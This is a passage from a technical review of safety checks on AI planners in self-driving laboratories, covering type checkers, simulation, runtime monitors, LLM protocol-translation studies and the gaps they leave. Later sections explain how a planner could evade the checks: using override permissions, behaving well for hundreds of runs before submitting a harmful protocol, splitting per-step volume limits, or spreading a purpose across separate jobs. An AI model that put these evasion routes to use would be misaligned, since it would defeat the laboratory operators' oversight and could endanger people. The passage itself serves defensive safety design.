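Progress and preservation together ensure that a program that type-checks never gets stuck. The program can take a step unless it has finished (progress), and what remains after that step still type-checks (preservation), so the same is true at every later step.

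BioScript's type checker can handle programs with sensors and loops. One example program copies DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling a droplet, and adds fresh liquid whenever a weight sensor shows that too much has evaporated. The checker gives each variable a type that covers everything the variable might contain and tests the mixing instruction against that type, so it doesn't have to predict how often liquid will be added. This avoids both the enormous number of possible paths through a protocol and the undecidability that affects exact checks of Turing-complete languages, but it also means that the checker rejects some safe programs.

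The researchers also proved that their software will find a valid assignment of types if one exists, so scientists do not have to write the types themselves. A rejection therefore means that the program breaks the typing rules, but not necessarily that the procedure is dangerous.

The guarantee applies to the formal model, and it depends on the table covering every unsafe interaction in that model. If the table omits a dangerous reaction, the proof is still correct, but the compiler can accept a program that causes an explosion. The compiler can also accept a combination that the agencies rate as Caution, because the table treats only Incompatible pairs as hazardous.

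Ott and colleagues note that BioScript's static checks cover reactivity groups but not temperature, pH, volume or concentration. A reaction that is gentle in an ice bath can be violent at 80 °C, but the checks give the same result for both. The table also covers only pairs of groups. BioScript can use it to follow the products of one reaction into the next, but a reaction that needs three substances together, such as two reagents and a catalyst, may not appear in it.

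### Five accidents and fourteen safe procedures

The researchers wrote five real accidents as BioScript programs. Three came from the American Industrial Hygiene Association. In the fourth, someone mixed two swimming-pool cleaners and produced a toxic gas. The fifth was an explosion that a student caused, perhaps deliberately. The compiler rejected all five programs and accepted all 14 procedures that the researchers knew to be safe. The type calculations took 1.6 seconds on average.

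These are good results from a small test. A checker that wrongly rejected 19% of safe procedures would still accept all 14 about one time in twenty, and one that caught only 55% of dangerous procedures would catch all five about as often. The accidents were also well documented, and such accidents are probably the easiest to catch with a table of known hazards.

False alarms are likely to be more common elsewhere, partly because the groups are large. The 9,800 chemicals are spread over 68 groups, an average of at least 144 per group, so an entry typically covers more than 20,000 pairs of chemicals. A single incompatible pair makes the compiler reject all of them.

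The other reason is that mixing can add groups to a liquid's type but never remove any. If a chemist neutralizes an acid with baking soda, the mixture keeps the type Acid, because a trace of acid might remain, and the compiler will reject any later step that is unsafe for acids. It would still reject those steps if the chemist diluted the mixture a thousandfold. That caution is reasonable for tiny droplets, where Ott and colleagues think leftover molecules can matter, but chemists neutralize acids all the time. A laboratory that makes chemicals would probably see many more false alarms than one that runs biological tests, because its purpose is to make substances react.

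BioScript deals with this by letting the programmer override the type system, so that the compiler prints its errors and warnings but still finishes compiling. This makes sense for a human chemist who needs a hazardous reaction and has prepared for it. If an AI planner has the same permission, the type system's checks are only advisory. Someone other than the planner has to control the override, as with XDL's hardware graph, and that arrangement will be hard to maintain if most of the alarms are false.

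### Running the protocol on simulated robots

A protocol can pass all these checks and still make one robot hit another, so PRISM first runs every generated protocol in its digital twin.

Hsu and colleagues started with the manufacturers' computer models of a pipetting robot, a robot arm and other machines. They added joints and solid surfaces, then arranged the models to match the real room. MADSci sends the simulated robots the same commands that it would send the real ones, so the test also covers the software that coordinates them. The simulator reports these problems:

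- two objects collide unexpectedly (it ignores intended contact, such as a gripper closing on a plate);
- a robot tries to pick up a plate that is not there, or to put down a plate that it is not holding;
- a position is out of reach, or a joint cannot make the movement.

When one of these happens, the run stops and the language model receives an English description of the error, including the names of any objects that collided. The model then revises the protocol. Hsu and colleagues ran one of the resulting protocols, a test that copies DNA and measures the amount, from start to finish on real robots without human intervention between steps.

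The quality of the simulation limits which errors it can find. The robots in PRISM move between preset positions, and the researchers aimed for a working layout rather than exact placement, so the simulator might miss a collision that occurs when somebody nudges a machine by a few millimetres. The simulator also leaves out liquids, chemical reactions and biology, so a protocol could pass even if the robot moved an empty plate through every step. Hsu and colleagues have a researcher review the final protocol because of these gaps and because a model might fix a collision by changing something the experiment needs.

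*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls for simulations that include some of the missing physics. Simple models would simulate routine steps in under a second, while detailed models of heat, fluid flow and reaction rates would be used for risky steps, such as work with new materials or reactions that might run out of control. The software would compare each prediction with the actual result and restrict the laboratory's work if they kept differing.

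A detailed model needs data, and new materials have the least. A simulator can calculate the temperature of a well-studied reaction, but for a new one somebody has to estimate how much heat it releases. The framework's suggestion is to simulate a range of possible values instead of one, which works if the true value lies within the range.

### Facts that change after compilation

Some conditions cannot be checked in advance because they might change before the step begins. Yang and colleagues' system, Experiment-as-Code, therefore runs some checks in advance and others later. The planner writes a description of the experiment, and a compiler turns the description into a graph of device operations.

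The static checks cover parameter ranges, equipment capabilities, the order of dependent steps and each device's safety limits. During the run, the software consults a central record of the laboratory to see whether a device is free, which mode it is in, whether its calibration is valid and what the surrounding conditions are. For example, the compiler can establish in advance that a heater can reach a requested 80 °C, but only a runtime check can establish that no other experiment is using it.

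The researchers installed the system in Clio, a small automated laboratory at the University of Michigan that studies battery liquids. Clio's original software always measured density and viscosity, even when nobody needed them. With Experiment-as-Code, the researchers requested only the electrical conductivity of lithium sulfate solutions. The compiler ordered the pump, valve and measurement commands so that no measurement began before the pump had finished. Clio tested six concentrations from 0.43 to 2.58 moles per kilogram of solvent, and the solution at 2.15 moles per kilogram conducted best.

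The results agreed with earlier work, so the system can run a real experiment correctly. They are limited evidence of safety, because the researchers ran a sensible experiment and did not measure how many faulty experiments the checks would stop.

Yang and colleagues point out hazards that ordinary device commands leave out. A centrifuge command gives a speed and a time, but the danger to people nearby also depends on what is in the tubes and whether the rotor has a sealed lid. A plate sealer can stay hot enough to burn someone after it has finished. They want the central record to include such facts so that the software can refuse to start the centrifuge or make the next step wait. Sensors could supply some of these facts, but people would have to enter others correctly.

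Calibration errors are harder to notice than breakdowns. An incubator with a faulty sensor may report the temperature the planner requested while the cells inside are too warm. The software can reject a device whose calibration has expired, but it may not detect a sensor that drifts the week after a successful calibration. An AI planner can make this worse by ordering a large batch of experiments before anyone notices the error.

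### Limits on a running experiment

*Safe-SDL* also proposes a method from control engineering, the *control barrier function*, for keeping a running experiment within its limits. The function assigns each state of the experiment a number h that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The controller limits how fast h can fall, and the limit gets stricter as h approaches zero.

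For a mixture that must stay below 75 °C, h can be 75 − T, where T is the temperature. A simple version of the rule is

dT/dt ≤ γ(75 − T)

where dT/dt is the rate of heating and γ is a constant that the engineers choose. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm by 5 °C per minute at 25 °C, by 1 °C per minute at 65 °C, and not at all at 75 °C. If the planner asks for 3 °C per minute at 65 °C, the controller reduces it to 1 °C per minute. It otherwise leaves the planner's commands alone, and it works the same way whether the request came from a mistake, a bad plan or an attempt to cause damage.

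The guarantee assumes that the equipment is powerful enough to enforce the rule. Suppose the reaction warms the mixture by 2 °C per minute and the cooler can remove only 1 °C per minute. Even at full cooling, the mixture warms by 1 °C per minute, which is more than the rule allows above 65 °C. The controller would have to act earlier to prevent this, for example by adding the reagent more slowly, and to do so it needs a model of the reaction's heat.

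A later paper, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to conditions that involve time. It proposes a gate that checks units, ranges, equipment reservations and other preconditions before each command, then monitors the run using *signal temporal logic*, a notation for rules such as "the temperature must stay below 75 °C for the next 30 minutes". Software can calculate a safety margin for such a rule. If the temperature peaks at 72 °C, the margin is 3 °C.

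The monitoring would continue while the robots are waiting, because a reaction can overheat even when no command is running. The design also marks old sensor readings as stale. When important readings are stale, the system can limit itself to taking measurements or ask a person to confirm the next action. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the design's safety systematically on real equipment, so it is unknown how often the gate would miss a hazard or stop a safe experiment.

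*Safe-SDL* combines simulation and live limits in a procedure modelled on database transactions. The planner submits a request, and the software reserves the equipment, simulates the change, tests the result against the safety limits, carries out the action and confirms the outcome. If something goes wrong, it aborts the action and rolls the system back. Unlike a database rollback, this cannot always restore the earlier state exactly. An abort can stop the pumps and start the cooling, but it cannot unmix two liquids, so the earlier tests have to catch errors that cannot be undone.

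### Valid protocols that are still unsafe

*Safe-SDL* calls the difference between a correctly written command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". It attributes the gap to language models that write fluently but understand the physical world poorly. Better models should make fewer mistakes about the physical world, but the gap would remain even if the planner understood chemistry perfectly, because a checker can accept a dangerous protocol whoever wrote it. Three kinds of danger can pass every check in the table.

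If a bottle marked "water" contains vinegar, BioScript gives it the type {Water} and allows the program to mix it with bleach. A live sensor might detect heat or gas afterwards, but to catch the mistake beforehand, the laboratory would have to test the liquid, for example by measuring its pH. That would be a sensible first step for some protocols, but it would not distinguish water from another neutral liquid.

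BioScript's software can assign a new chemical to groups based on its structure, so it does not need every substance on its list, but it does need to know how the groups react. The operator has to decide what the checker does when that information is missing. Rejecting every unknown combination is safer but would block much of the research that people want AI planners to do, while accepting them all gives no protection where the planner is exploring something new.

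BioScript's table describes what happens when chemicals meet, such as a fire or a toxic gas. A well-controlled reaction can still produce something that a person could use to cause harm. A language could require the planner to state the product's purpose, but a compiler could check only that the field contains text. Comparing the expected product with a list of prohibited substances would be more useful, though it needs a reliable prediction of the product and would miss anything not on the list.

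*Safe-SDL* adds human oversight to its technical checks. It describes six levels of autonomy, from manual work to full independence. A laboratory must complete many successful operations, typically hundreds, before it moves from continuous human monitoring to independent work within fixed limits. If later runs resemble earlier ones, a record of 300 runs without an incident is good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the incident rate is below about 1%. This is a reasonable way to measure accidents, but it is much weaker evidence about a planner that could behave well for 300 runs and then submit a harmful protocol that passes the same checks.

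## How well language models write laboratory protocols

A compiler's checks matter only if the planner can write the language. Language models learn mostly from public text, which contains a lot of Python and very little XDL or Symbolic Lab Language, so a laboratory that accepted only an obscure language might have unintentionally excluded AI planners. This was a real barrier in 2023, but it disappeared once researchers put the language's manual in the prompt.

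### GPT-3 and the XDL manual

Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Errors are Useful Prompts*, asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to convert ten chemistry procedures to XDL without explaining what XDL was. None of the answers was XDL, and most simply reworded the English. The researchers then built CLAIRify, which explains the language and puts the model in a verifier loop:

1. The software gives the model an English procedure and a description of XDL, including the available steps and their parameters. It can also list the laboratory's vessels and reagents.
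2. The model writes a complete XDL file.
3. The verifier, an ordinary rule-based program, checks that the file is well-formed and that every step exists. Each step must have all its required parameters and no forbidden ones. The file must also declare every vessel and reagent it uses, and these must match the laboratory's list if there is one.
4. If the verifier finds errors, the software sends the model the original prompt again, together with the faulty file and a list of the errors.
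5. The model revises the file until the verifier finds no errors or the software reaches its limit of ten rounds.

Suppose a robot has a single vessel called "beaker", and the procedure adds vinegar to red cabbage juice. A faulty line, the resulting errors and the corrected line might look like this:

```
<Add vessel="bowl" reagent="vinegar" quantity="10 g"/>
     error: "quantity" is not a permitted property of Add
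     error: "bowl" is not in the hardware list
<Add vessel="beaker" reagent="vinegar" amount="10 g"/>
```

In a trial with ten procedures, the model produced no valid XDL files when the software reported only that the XDL was wrong, three when it received the latest list of errors, and all ten when it also received its previous file.

The main comparison was with SynthReader, the rule-based translator from Cronin's group:

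| Test | SynthReader | CLAIRify |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a plan for a published synthesis | 92 of 108 | 105 of 108 |
| Expert chemists preferred its plan (20 ties) | 13 of 108 | 75 of 108 |
| Produced a plan for a simple task with edible ingredients | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

SynthReader probably failed on the simple tasks because they were written as short commands, unlike the journal prose it was built for. CLAIRify handled both styles, although GPT-3's limited memory restricted the test to published procedures under 1,000 characters. A robot arm carried out some of the simple tasks, including changing the colour of cabbage juice.

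### Validity, fidelity and experimental success

CLAIRify's verifier could accept a file that described the wrong experiment. In one published procedure, the chemist cools a solution to 0 °C and then adds a second solution drop by drop. CLAIRify's version instead cools the still-empty flask meant for the second solution for three minutes, a time not given in the source, and later combines the solutions without specifying slow addition. Skreta and colleagues rightly present this translation as an improvement on SynthReader's, which contained only a single Add step with a volume of zero.

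Three measures help to separate these kinds of success:

- **Validity** means that the protocol follows the language's rules and fits the equipment that the laboratory has declared.
- **Fidelity** means that it describes the same experiment as the source.
- **Experimental success** means that running it gives the intended result.

A protocol can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the source calls for adding 10 g of vinegar to cabbage juice and the model writes 12 g, the file is valid and the juice still turns pink, but the protocol is unfaithful to the source. A faithful translation of a published synthesis will fail if the synthesis itself does not work.

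Fidelity is also of little help when the source omits a value, such as the centrifuge speed in an example from *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* (Shi, Meng and colleagues, 2024).

CLAIRify's 105 out of 108 measures validity, while BPL-COGEN's score of 95.1 measures fidelity. The chemists' preferences are weaker evidence of fidelity, because the better of two translations can still be wrong. The chemists found that CLAIRify sometimes reused a vessel without washing it. It also turned "heat at the boiling point until it becomes white" into a heating step with the temperature "boiling point" and the time "until it becomes white". The verifier accepted these values because it checked that the parameters were present, but not that they were numbers with units.

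### A caffeine sample with an air bubble

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, report that GPT-4 did not know Symbolic Lab Language, so they gave Coscientist, their GPT-4-based system, Emerald Cloud Lab's documentation. GPT-4 first picked the right function for the task from a guide to the available experiments. A separate GPT-4 model then summarized that function's documentation, and Coscientist's planner used the summary to write the code.

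The task was to analyze a caffeine standard by high-performance liquid chromatography, which separates the components of a sample by pumping it through a packed column. The code was valid and ran at Emerald Cloud Lab, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the caffeine.

Valid code could not prevent the bubble, because the request would have been identical with or without it. Symbolic Lab Language checks the options against their permitted values and the sample's record, but a bubble depends on the liquid and the needle at the moment of injection. For example, air can enter if the needle tip is above the liquid or if the vial contains less than the database lists. The laboratory would need a sensor or an automatic check of the results to catch it. Boiko and colleagues draw a similar lesson about quality control in cloud laboratories.

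Emerald's software handled some of the chemistry in the experiment by choosing the column, the liquids to pump through it and how their proportions changed during the run. GPT-4 had learned enough of the language to order a standard measurement, but it did not have to design one.

A model with a camera might notice some physical problems, but current models are unreliable at this. *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,000 questions about real laboratory images and videos. The models could follow the general course of an experiment but had trouble recognizing specific apparatus, the state of materials and safety violations. Models specialized in chemistry did not consistently beat general ones.

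### Models writing XDL in 2026

In *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on the same collection of syntheses that Skreta and colleagues used. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do.

Their system adds two checks to the verifier loop. An XDL parser first checks for syntax and unit errors and for missing equipment or reagents. GPT-4o then compares the XDL with the source and lists any discrepancies. Finally, the software simulates the procedure on a particular robot, which catches problems such as a temperature outside the robot's range. The model has up to six rounds to correct its work.

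In three random samples of 50 procedures, GPT-4o produced valid XDL for 149 of the 150, and 142 passed all three checks. Pagel and colleagues then removed some of the reference material that the system normally consults:

| Reference material available | Valid XDL | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 75 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| No library of earlier XDL translations | 75 of 75 | 67 of 75 |
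| No library, chemical data or notes on ambiguous phrases | 74 of 75 | 64 of 75 |

Validity was almost perfect in every case, and the extra knowledge seemed to help with the later checks, though chance could explain some of the small difference between 64 and 70. One file produced without the extra knowledge passed every check even though its temperature was too high for refluxing a methanol solution.

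The researchers ran six of the translated syntheses, four on a Chemputer and two on an Opentrons robot. Five gave the intended product. The sixth, for a sugar compound, produced no detectable reaction. The published procedure called for 30 extractions, and the model had changed this to three because 30 looked like a mistake. A chemist then followed the published procedure closely and could not make it work either, so it probably omitted something important.

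The model also had to use substitutes where XDL lacked a suitable step. A German procedure called for lifting the flask halfway out of a hot oil bath. XDL cannot describe this, so the model lowered the temperature from 65 to 50 °C instead, and the synthesis worked. Pagel and colleagues collected 350 instructions that XDL could not express exactly and grouped them into 26 suggested additions, such as control over the rate of heating.

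Weaker models still seem to fail because the language is unfamiliar to them. Two open models with up to 70 billion parameters produced no valid XDL in this system, even though the system supplies the XDL documentation. A laboratory operator cannot rely on this unfamiliarity as a limit for long, because the operator does not control which model a customer uses. XDL and Symbolic Lab Language both have public documentation, and a planner needs only enough of it to write the next experiment.

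### One model checking another

In Pagel and colleagues' system, GPT-4o both wrote the XDL and judged its fidelity, so it may have missed some of its own errors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* with 30 protocols for ELISA, a common test that uses antibodies to measure a substance.

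In one system, a language model turns English text into a structured protocol, and fixed rules turn that protocol into robot commands. A second model, the validator, compares the protocol and commands with the original text and either approves them or returns a list of errors. The first model gets up to three attempts. The researchers tested seven models as writers with three as validators. They scored the results by how many values and commands matched an answer prepared by experts, with a penalty for additions.

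Only one validator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved the results much:

| Writer | Accuracy before correction | After correction with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.931 | About 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick | About 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.35 to 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.069 | About 0.13 |

The other two validators, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, approved faulty work too readily, so they gave the writers few errors to correct. GPT-5 was an excellent writer, but as a validator it was too lenient with other models' work as well as its own. Using different models to write and validate was therefore not enough to solve the problem.

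Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have approved many bad translations. It eventually passed about 40% of the protocols from GPT-4.1-nano, whose average accuracy was about 0.13. If every rejected protocol had scored zero, the approved ones would still have averaged only about 0.33 (0.13 / 0.4).

A model that checks protocols can also be too strict. *AEGIS* (2026) tested checkers for Opentrons protocols and found that GPT-4o, working without a set of fixed rules, flagged ten of eleven supposedly correct protocols. Rules alone scored 0.741 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, while the best combinations of rules and a model scored 0.968. Two of the eleven protocols, both Opentrons tutorial scripts for serial dilution, turned out to reuse pipette tips wrongly. In the blue dye experiment, a script with this mistake would still be valid, but the reused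 tip could carry strong dye into a weaker well.

Fixed rules also helped with writing robot commands. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-5 produce the commands directly, it was slower and less accurate than the rules, and it made mistakes with pipette tips, positions and the order of steps. One instruction to wash a plate four times becomes 34 commands, which gives a model many chances to make a mistake.

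The researchers also ran a protein measurement on the robot, using a translation that had passed at the first attempt. The readings rose steadily across protein standards from 5 to 25 micrograms per millilitre, which showed that the robot had followed the procedure, but the five diluted serum samples measured between about 2.2 and 4.5, below the weakest standard. The translation was valid and faithful, but it could not correct a poor choice of dilution made beforehand. A careful scientist would probably repeat the measurement with less diluted samples.

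### Repairing a protocol before compiling it

*LabCompiler* tries to correct mistakes in the source protocol before compiling it. A model looks for errors, proposes the smallest change that would fix them and checks that the rest of the protocol is unchanged. The model has up to 12 rounds to do this, and it leaves a question for a person if the text lacks the information to answer it. The software then expresses the protocol in 26 types of action and assigns groups of actions to any of 45 devices, or to a person if no device is suitable.

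The developers tested the repair stage on 2,000 biology protocols, each with one deliberate error. A full repair earned two points and a partial one earned one, and the developers converted the results to a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows a version with notes from 400 practice examples:

| Error in the protocol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler | LabCompiler with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
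| Missing critical step | 39.0 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Vague instruction | 26.8 | 25.3 | 30.6 | 35.3 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 52.6 | 61.2 | 54.0 | 63.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 55.3 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 72.4 |
| Average | 43.4 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 54.0 |

LabCompiler uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which averaged 35.9 on its own, so the procedure around the model made a substantial difference. Without the notes, LabCompiler barely beat Claude Opus 5, and a coding agent using GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well. The notes came from examples with the same four kinds of error as the test, which could have made it too easy. But the notes also raised the score from 45.8 to 55.5 on 259 protocols with natural mistakes, written by teams in the student competition iGEM.

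All the systems did worst on vague instructions. Better reasoning may not help much with these, because the rest of the text may not reveal the missing value.

A second test measured how well the systems turned 100 protocols into work for particular devices:

| Measure | LabCompiler | Best model on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks assigned correctly to a device or a person | 74.7% | 63.2% |
| Automated tasks with code that passed the device's checks | 63.3% | 50.4% |
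| Fidelity of the code, out of 100 | 53.8 | 46.4 |

The fidelity scores understate the quality of the working code, because a task without working code counts as zero. Dividing fidelity by the share of tasks with working code gives roughly 85 for LabCompiler and 92 for Claude Opus 5, the best single model on both measures. Opus 5's code was not necessarily better, since it may have succeeded mainly on the easier tasks. Still, these results suggest that the details of particular devices caused more trouble than understanding the experiment.

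Models therefore still lack some knowledge, more about equipment than about the language, but error messages can quickly supply it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a model writing Opentrons scripts for a routine molecular biology procedure. Its most common mistakes were in the exact names of plates and the commands for the robot's gripper. The model consistently fixed these in one round after seeing the error message, and all three physical runs then succeeded.

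### Why error messages improve validity first

A verifier loop can correct only the errors that the verifier detects. Suppose a draft has eight errors that break the language's rules and two wrong values that the rules permit. If the model fixes three-quarters of the detectable errors in each round, the expected number after n rounds is

8 × (1/4)ⁿ + 2

The first term falls from 8 to 2, then to 0.5 and 0.125, while the two wrong values remain. Once the detectable errors are gone, the verifier accepts the file and the loop stops.

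The loop of verifying and correcting a protocol can introduce wrong values. Of the 642 errors that CLAIRify's verifier reported in the published syntheses, 306 were missing parameters. If the verifier reports that a heating step has no duration, the model can clear the error by entering any duration, even a guess.

To improve fidelity, a checker must compare the protocol with something outside the language's rules, such as the original text. In a separate test of 400 protocols, LabCompiler's repeated checks raised the repair score by 10.4 points for contradictions between steps but by only 1.7 for missing steps, probably because both contradictory steps are in the text, while detecting a missing step requires some knowledge of biology.

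Feedback from experiments is slower and harder to interpret than feedback from a verifier, which can check a file in seconds and identify the faulty step. The Chemputer took 102 hours to synthesize sildenafil, so ten attempts would take about six weeks, and a flask with no product does not show which step was wrong. The three successful runs in *ABC-Bench* avoided most of this difficulty because the procedure was already well established, and the model mainly had to get the robot's commands right. A planner working on a new reaction has no such procedure to copy, and valid code is little evidence that the reaction will work.

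## What a capable planner can do with permitted steps alone

Suppose a planner can reach a laboratory's machines only by submitting experiments in the laboratory's own language. Even if the planner writes the language fluently and knows more chemistry than the people who designed the checks, it is bound by the same rules as everyone else. Whether a protocol passes depends on its contents, the hardware graph and the reagent records, not on the ability of its author.

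As long as the rules, equipment and reagents stay the same, the checker accepts the same set of protocols from a first-year student as from the best chemist in the world. A better planner cannot enlarge that set, but it can find more of the useful protocols in it.

Suppose a planner wants a dye of an exact shade, and let T be the protocols in V that produce it. If T is empty, no planner can get the shade with an accepted protocol. If T contains even one protocol, success depends on the search. When each independent attempt has a probability p of landing in T, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

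1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a billion, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is about one in a million. For a planner that understands colour well enough to be right once in a hundred attempts, that chance is 99.996%, under the same language and checks.

A record of failures is therefore weak evidence that a limit will hold. After a thousand failed attempts, an operator still cannot tell whether T is empty or the planners searched poorly. The limit will hold against better planners only if T is empty; otherwise, it will weaken as planners improve.

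### How many protocols a short list allows

A short list of operations can make V look small. The 26 action types in *LabCompiler* would fit on one page, but a protocol of 50 steps can use them in

26⁵⁰ ≈ 5.6 × 10⁷⁰

different sequences. This counts only the order of the actions, before anyone chooses a volume, temperature or reagent. A computer that had examined a billion sequences per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

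Nearly all the sequences are useless, like one made up of fifty plate readings in a row. But even if only one in 10²⁴ made sense, more than 10⁴⁶ would remain. None of the sequences contains a loop, so a language can describe more experiments than anyone could list without being Turing complete.

The count is also a poor measure of how much a rule restricts. Deleting one action type cuts the number of sequences by 86%, to 25⁵⁰. If the deleted action is centrifuging, the laboratory can still separate many solids from liquids by filtering, so it may lose few of its products. Deleting the only action that adds liquid would remove just as many sequences but end most of the laboratory's work.

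This set is too large to search by trial and error, so chemists narrow it by working backwards from the result they want.

### Working backwards from a molecule

In *retrosynthesis*, a planner takes the target molecule, finds a reaction that could produce it from simpler ones, and repeats the process on those until it can buy every remaining molecule.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5.5 does this in *Rachel*, a software environment that offers predefined chemical operations and also lets the model propose its own. Rachel tries each proposed reaction in software and checks, for example, that every atom in the product has a source. Some failures block a proposal, while others return a warning for the model to consider. Accepted reactions become part of the route, and the model decides what to work on next.

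After the model finished, a separate audit looked up every starting material in a public database. A route counted as complete only if each material had a database entry and a listed vendor, or if the chemist could make it by an approved method from materials that had both. Li and colleagues used 120 targets from a standard collection and 25 difficult ones. Most of the difficult targets came from studies published after GPT-5.5's reported knowledge cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorized their routes.

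| What chose the steps | Standard targets completed | Difficult targets completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Rachel | 111 of 120 | 24 of 25 |
| GPT-5.5 without Rachel | 95 of 120 | 15 of 25 |
| Three fixed rules in Rachel | 6 to 15 of 120 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5, predefined operations only | Not tested | 2 of 25 |
| GPT-5.5 without a stored overall plan | Not tested | 17 of 25 |
| GPT-5.5 without local planning notes | Not tested | 16 of 25 |
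| GPT-5.5 without detailed error messages | Not tested | 18 of 25 |

The three fixed rules chose among reactions that had already passed Rachel's checks. One took the reaction that simplified the molecule most, another took the one with the highest built-in score, and the third chose at random. Although 70% of the candidates passed, the rules rarely assembled them into a complete route. A reaction can look good by itself but leave behind a molecule that is very hard to make.

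The comparison exaggerates the value of better choices because GPT-5.5 could also invent reactions, which gave it more possible steps. The runs without planning aids are a fairer test because the model could still propose its own chemistry. In those runs, it completed 16 or 17 difficult routes instead of 24. Each condition had only one run per target, so the exact differences are uncertain.

When Li and colleagues removed the model's ability to propose reactions and left it with a predefined list, it completed only two routes, down from 24, even though it had the same planning aids. A closed list of operations can therefore restrict even a capable planner, but it can also rule out most of the useful work. A longer list would have allowed more routes but restricted the model less.

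Nobody carried out these plans in a laboratory. Li and colleagues also used two models to predict what each reaction would produce. On 58 of the standard targets, both models included the intended product among their top ten predictions for 57% of Rachel's steps, compared with 72% for the reference routes. On the difficult targets, the figure was 22%. A mismatch can be the prediction model's error, but many of the routes would probably need changes before they worked.

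### From a reaction to a procedure

A route lists the reactions, but someone still has to choose the solvents, the order of addition, the times and temperatures, and a way to purify the product. A laboratory language requires these details but doesn't supply good values for them, so inexperienced planners used to get stuck here.

In *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model called QFANG to write the whole procedure from a reaction equation. They used GPT-4o to turn descriptions of 905,990 reactions, mostly from patents, into sequences of actions, each belonging to one of 24 types. They then trained open models on part of this collection and tested them on patents published later.

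GPT-5 graded the results out of 100 against the published procedures. The best version of QFANG scored 78.2, while GPT-5, given three similar reactions as examples, scored 67.8. Published procedures altered in harmless ways, such as using a different name for the same solvent, scored 90.5. Those altered to have a nonsensical reagent or two steps in the wrong order scored about 39. The grader could therefore recognize serious mistakes, but it judged only the text, so its scores can't replace an experiment.

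QFANG can also write different procedures for different goals. For one common type of reaction, Liu and colleagues asked for low cost and got a 16-hour procedure with cheap reagents. When they asked for the highest purity regardless of cost, the model's procedure used more expensive reagents and a reaction time of two hours. Both procedures use ordinary operations, and a syntax checker would not distinguish between them.

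The best version of QFANG has only 8 billion parameters, so this knowledge does not require an enormous model. Laboratories can no longer rely as much on customers failing because they cannot fill in the details.

A planner can also run experiments to find better values than people have found. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes GPT-5 working with the cloud laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks on *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell components without living cells. Over repeated rounds of experiments, the system cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best previous method and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%.

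### Limits on one step and limits on a total

Many rules in laboratory languages apply to one step at a time. Emerald Cloud Lab's pattern for a transfer accepts up to 20 litres. Even a simple planner can move 200 litres of buffer, a harmless salt solution, by ordering ten 20-litre transfers, each of which passes the pattern.

To limit the total, the software has to keep a running sum. If vᵢ is the volume of transfer i and B is the budget, the rule after k transfers is

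v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ ≤ B

With a budget of 50 litres, the software accepts the first two 20-litre transfers and rejects the third, which would bring the total to 60. The rule works the same way however capable the planner is, because rewording or reordering the transfers doesn't change their total.

*Safe-SDL* allows for rules of this kind. It borrows the idea of an *operational design domain* from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. In a laboratory, the software keeps a record x of temperatures, pressures, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. Each safety rule requires that a function c(x) not exceed zero. For the buffer, c(x) is the total so far minus 50 litres.

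The operator has to decide what the total covers. A total that resets with each protocol limits only what that protocol can use, so limiting a customer's overall use requires a record that carries over between jobs. The record also needs to match the physical stock, accounting for anything spilled or poured away.

A budget mostly affects research that needs a lot of data. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* points out that an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions while a human team runs dozens, and that reagent costs then become the main constraint. So laboratories already have a commercial reason to track their totals, but a tight safety budget could end a study like that one before it found the cheaper recipe.

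Budgets also protect less in biology. Tobias and Wahab note that automated laboratories usually handle small amounts, which limits the damage from most chemical accidents, but living organisms can multiply after a release.

### Patterns that no single job contains

Volumes are easy to add up across jobs, but other patterns are harder to describe in a rule. In a long search for a cheaper recipe, for example, each job mixes some ingredients and measures the result. Checking one job alone reveals an ordinary mixture, because the search is visible only in how each recipe depends on earlier results.

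A checker that examines jobs separately can approve all twenty jobs in a series without assessing what they do together. Better rules for single jobs cannot fully solve this, because the missing information is in the other jobs.

The product of one job may also become a reagent in a later one, when the checker has only the information on the label and in the database record. BioScript's compatibility rule tracks a liquid only within a single program, so a laboratory that wants the same protection across programs has to store the liquid's type with the bottle.

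Checking a series therefore requires a history of each customer's jobs, materials and products, and a person or program to review it. This would cause problems even if every customer were honest. A drug company may not want a cloud laboratory to work out what it is developing, so some customers would take confidential projects elsewhere. Good research also contains many unusual patterns, so other customers would wait while staff investigated false alarms.

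### Why the steps do not reveal the purpose

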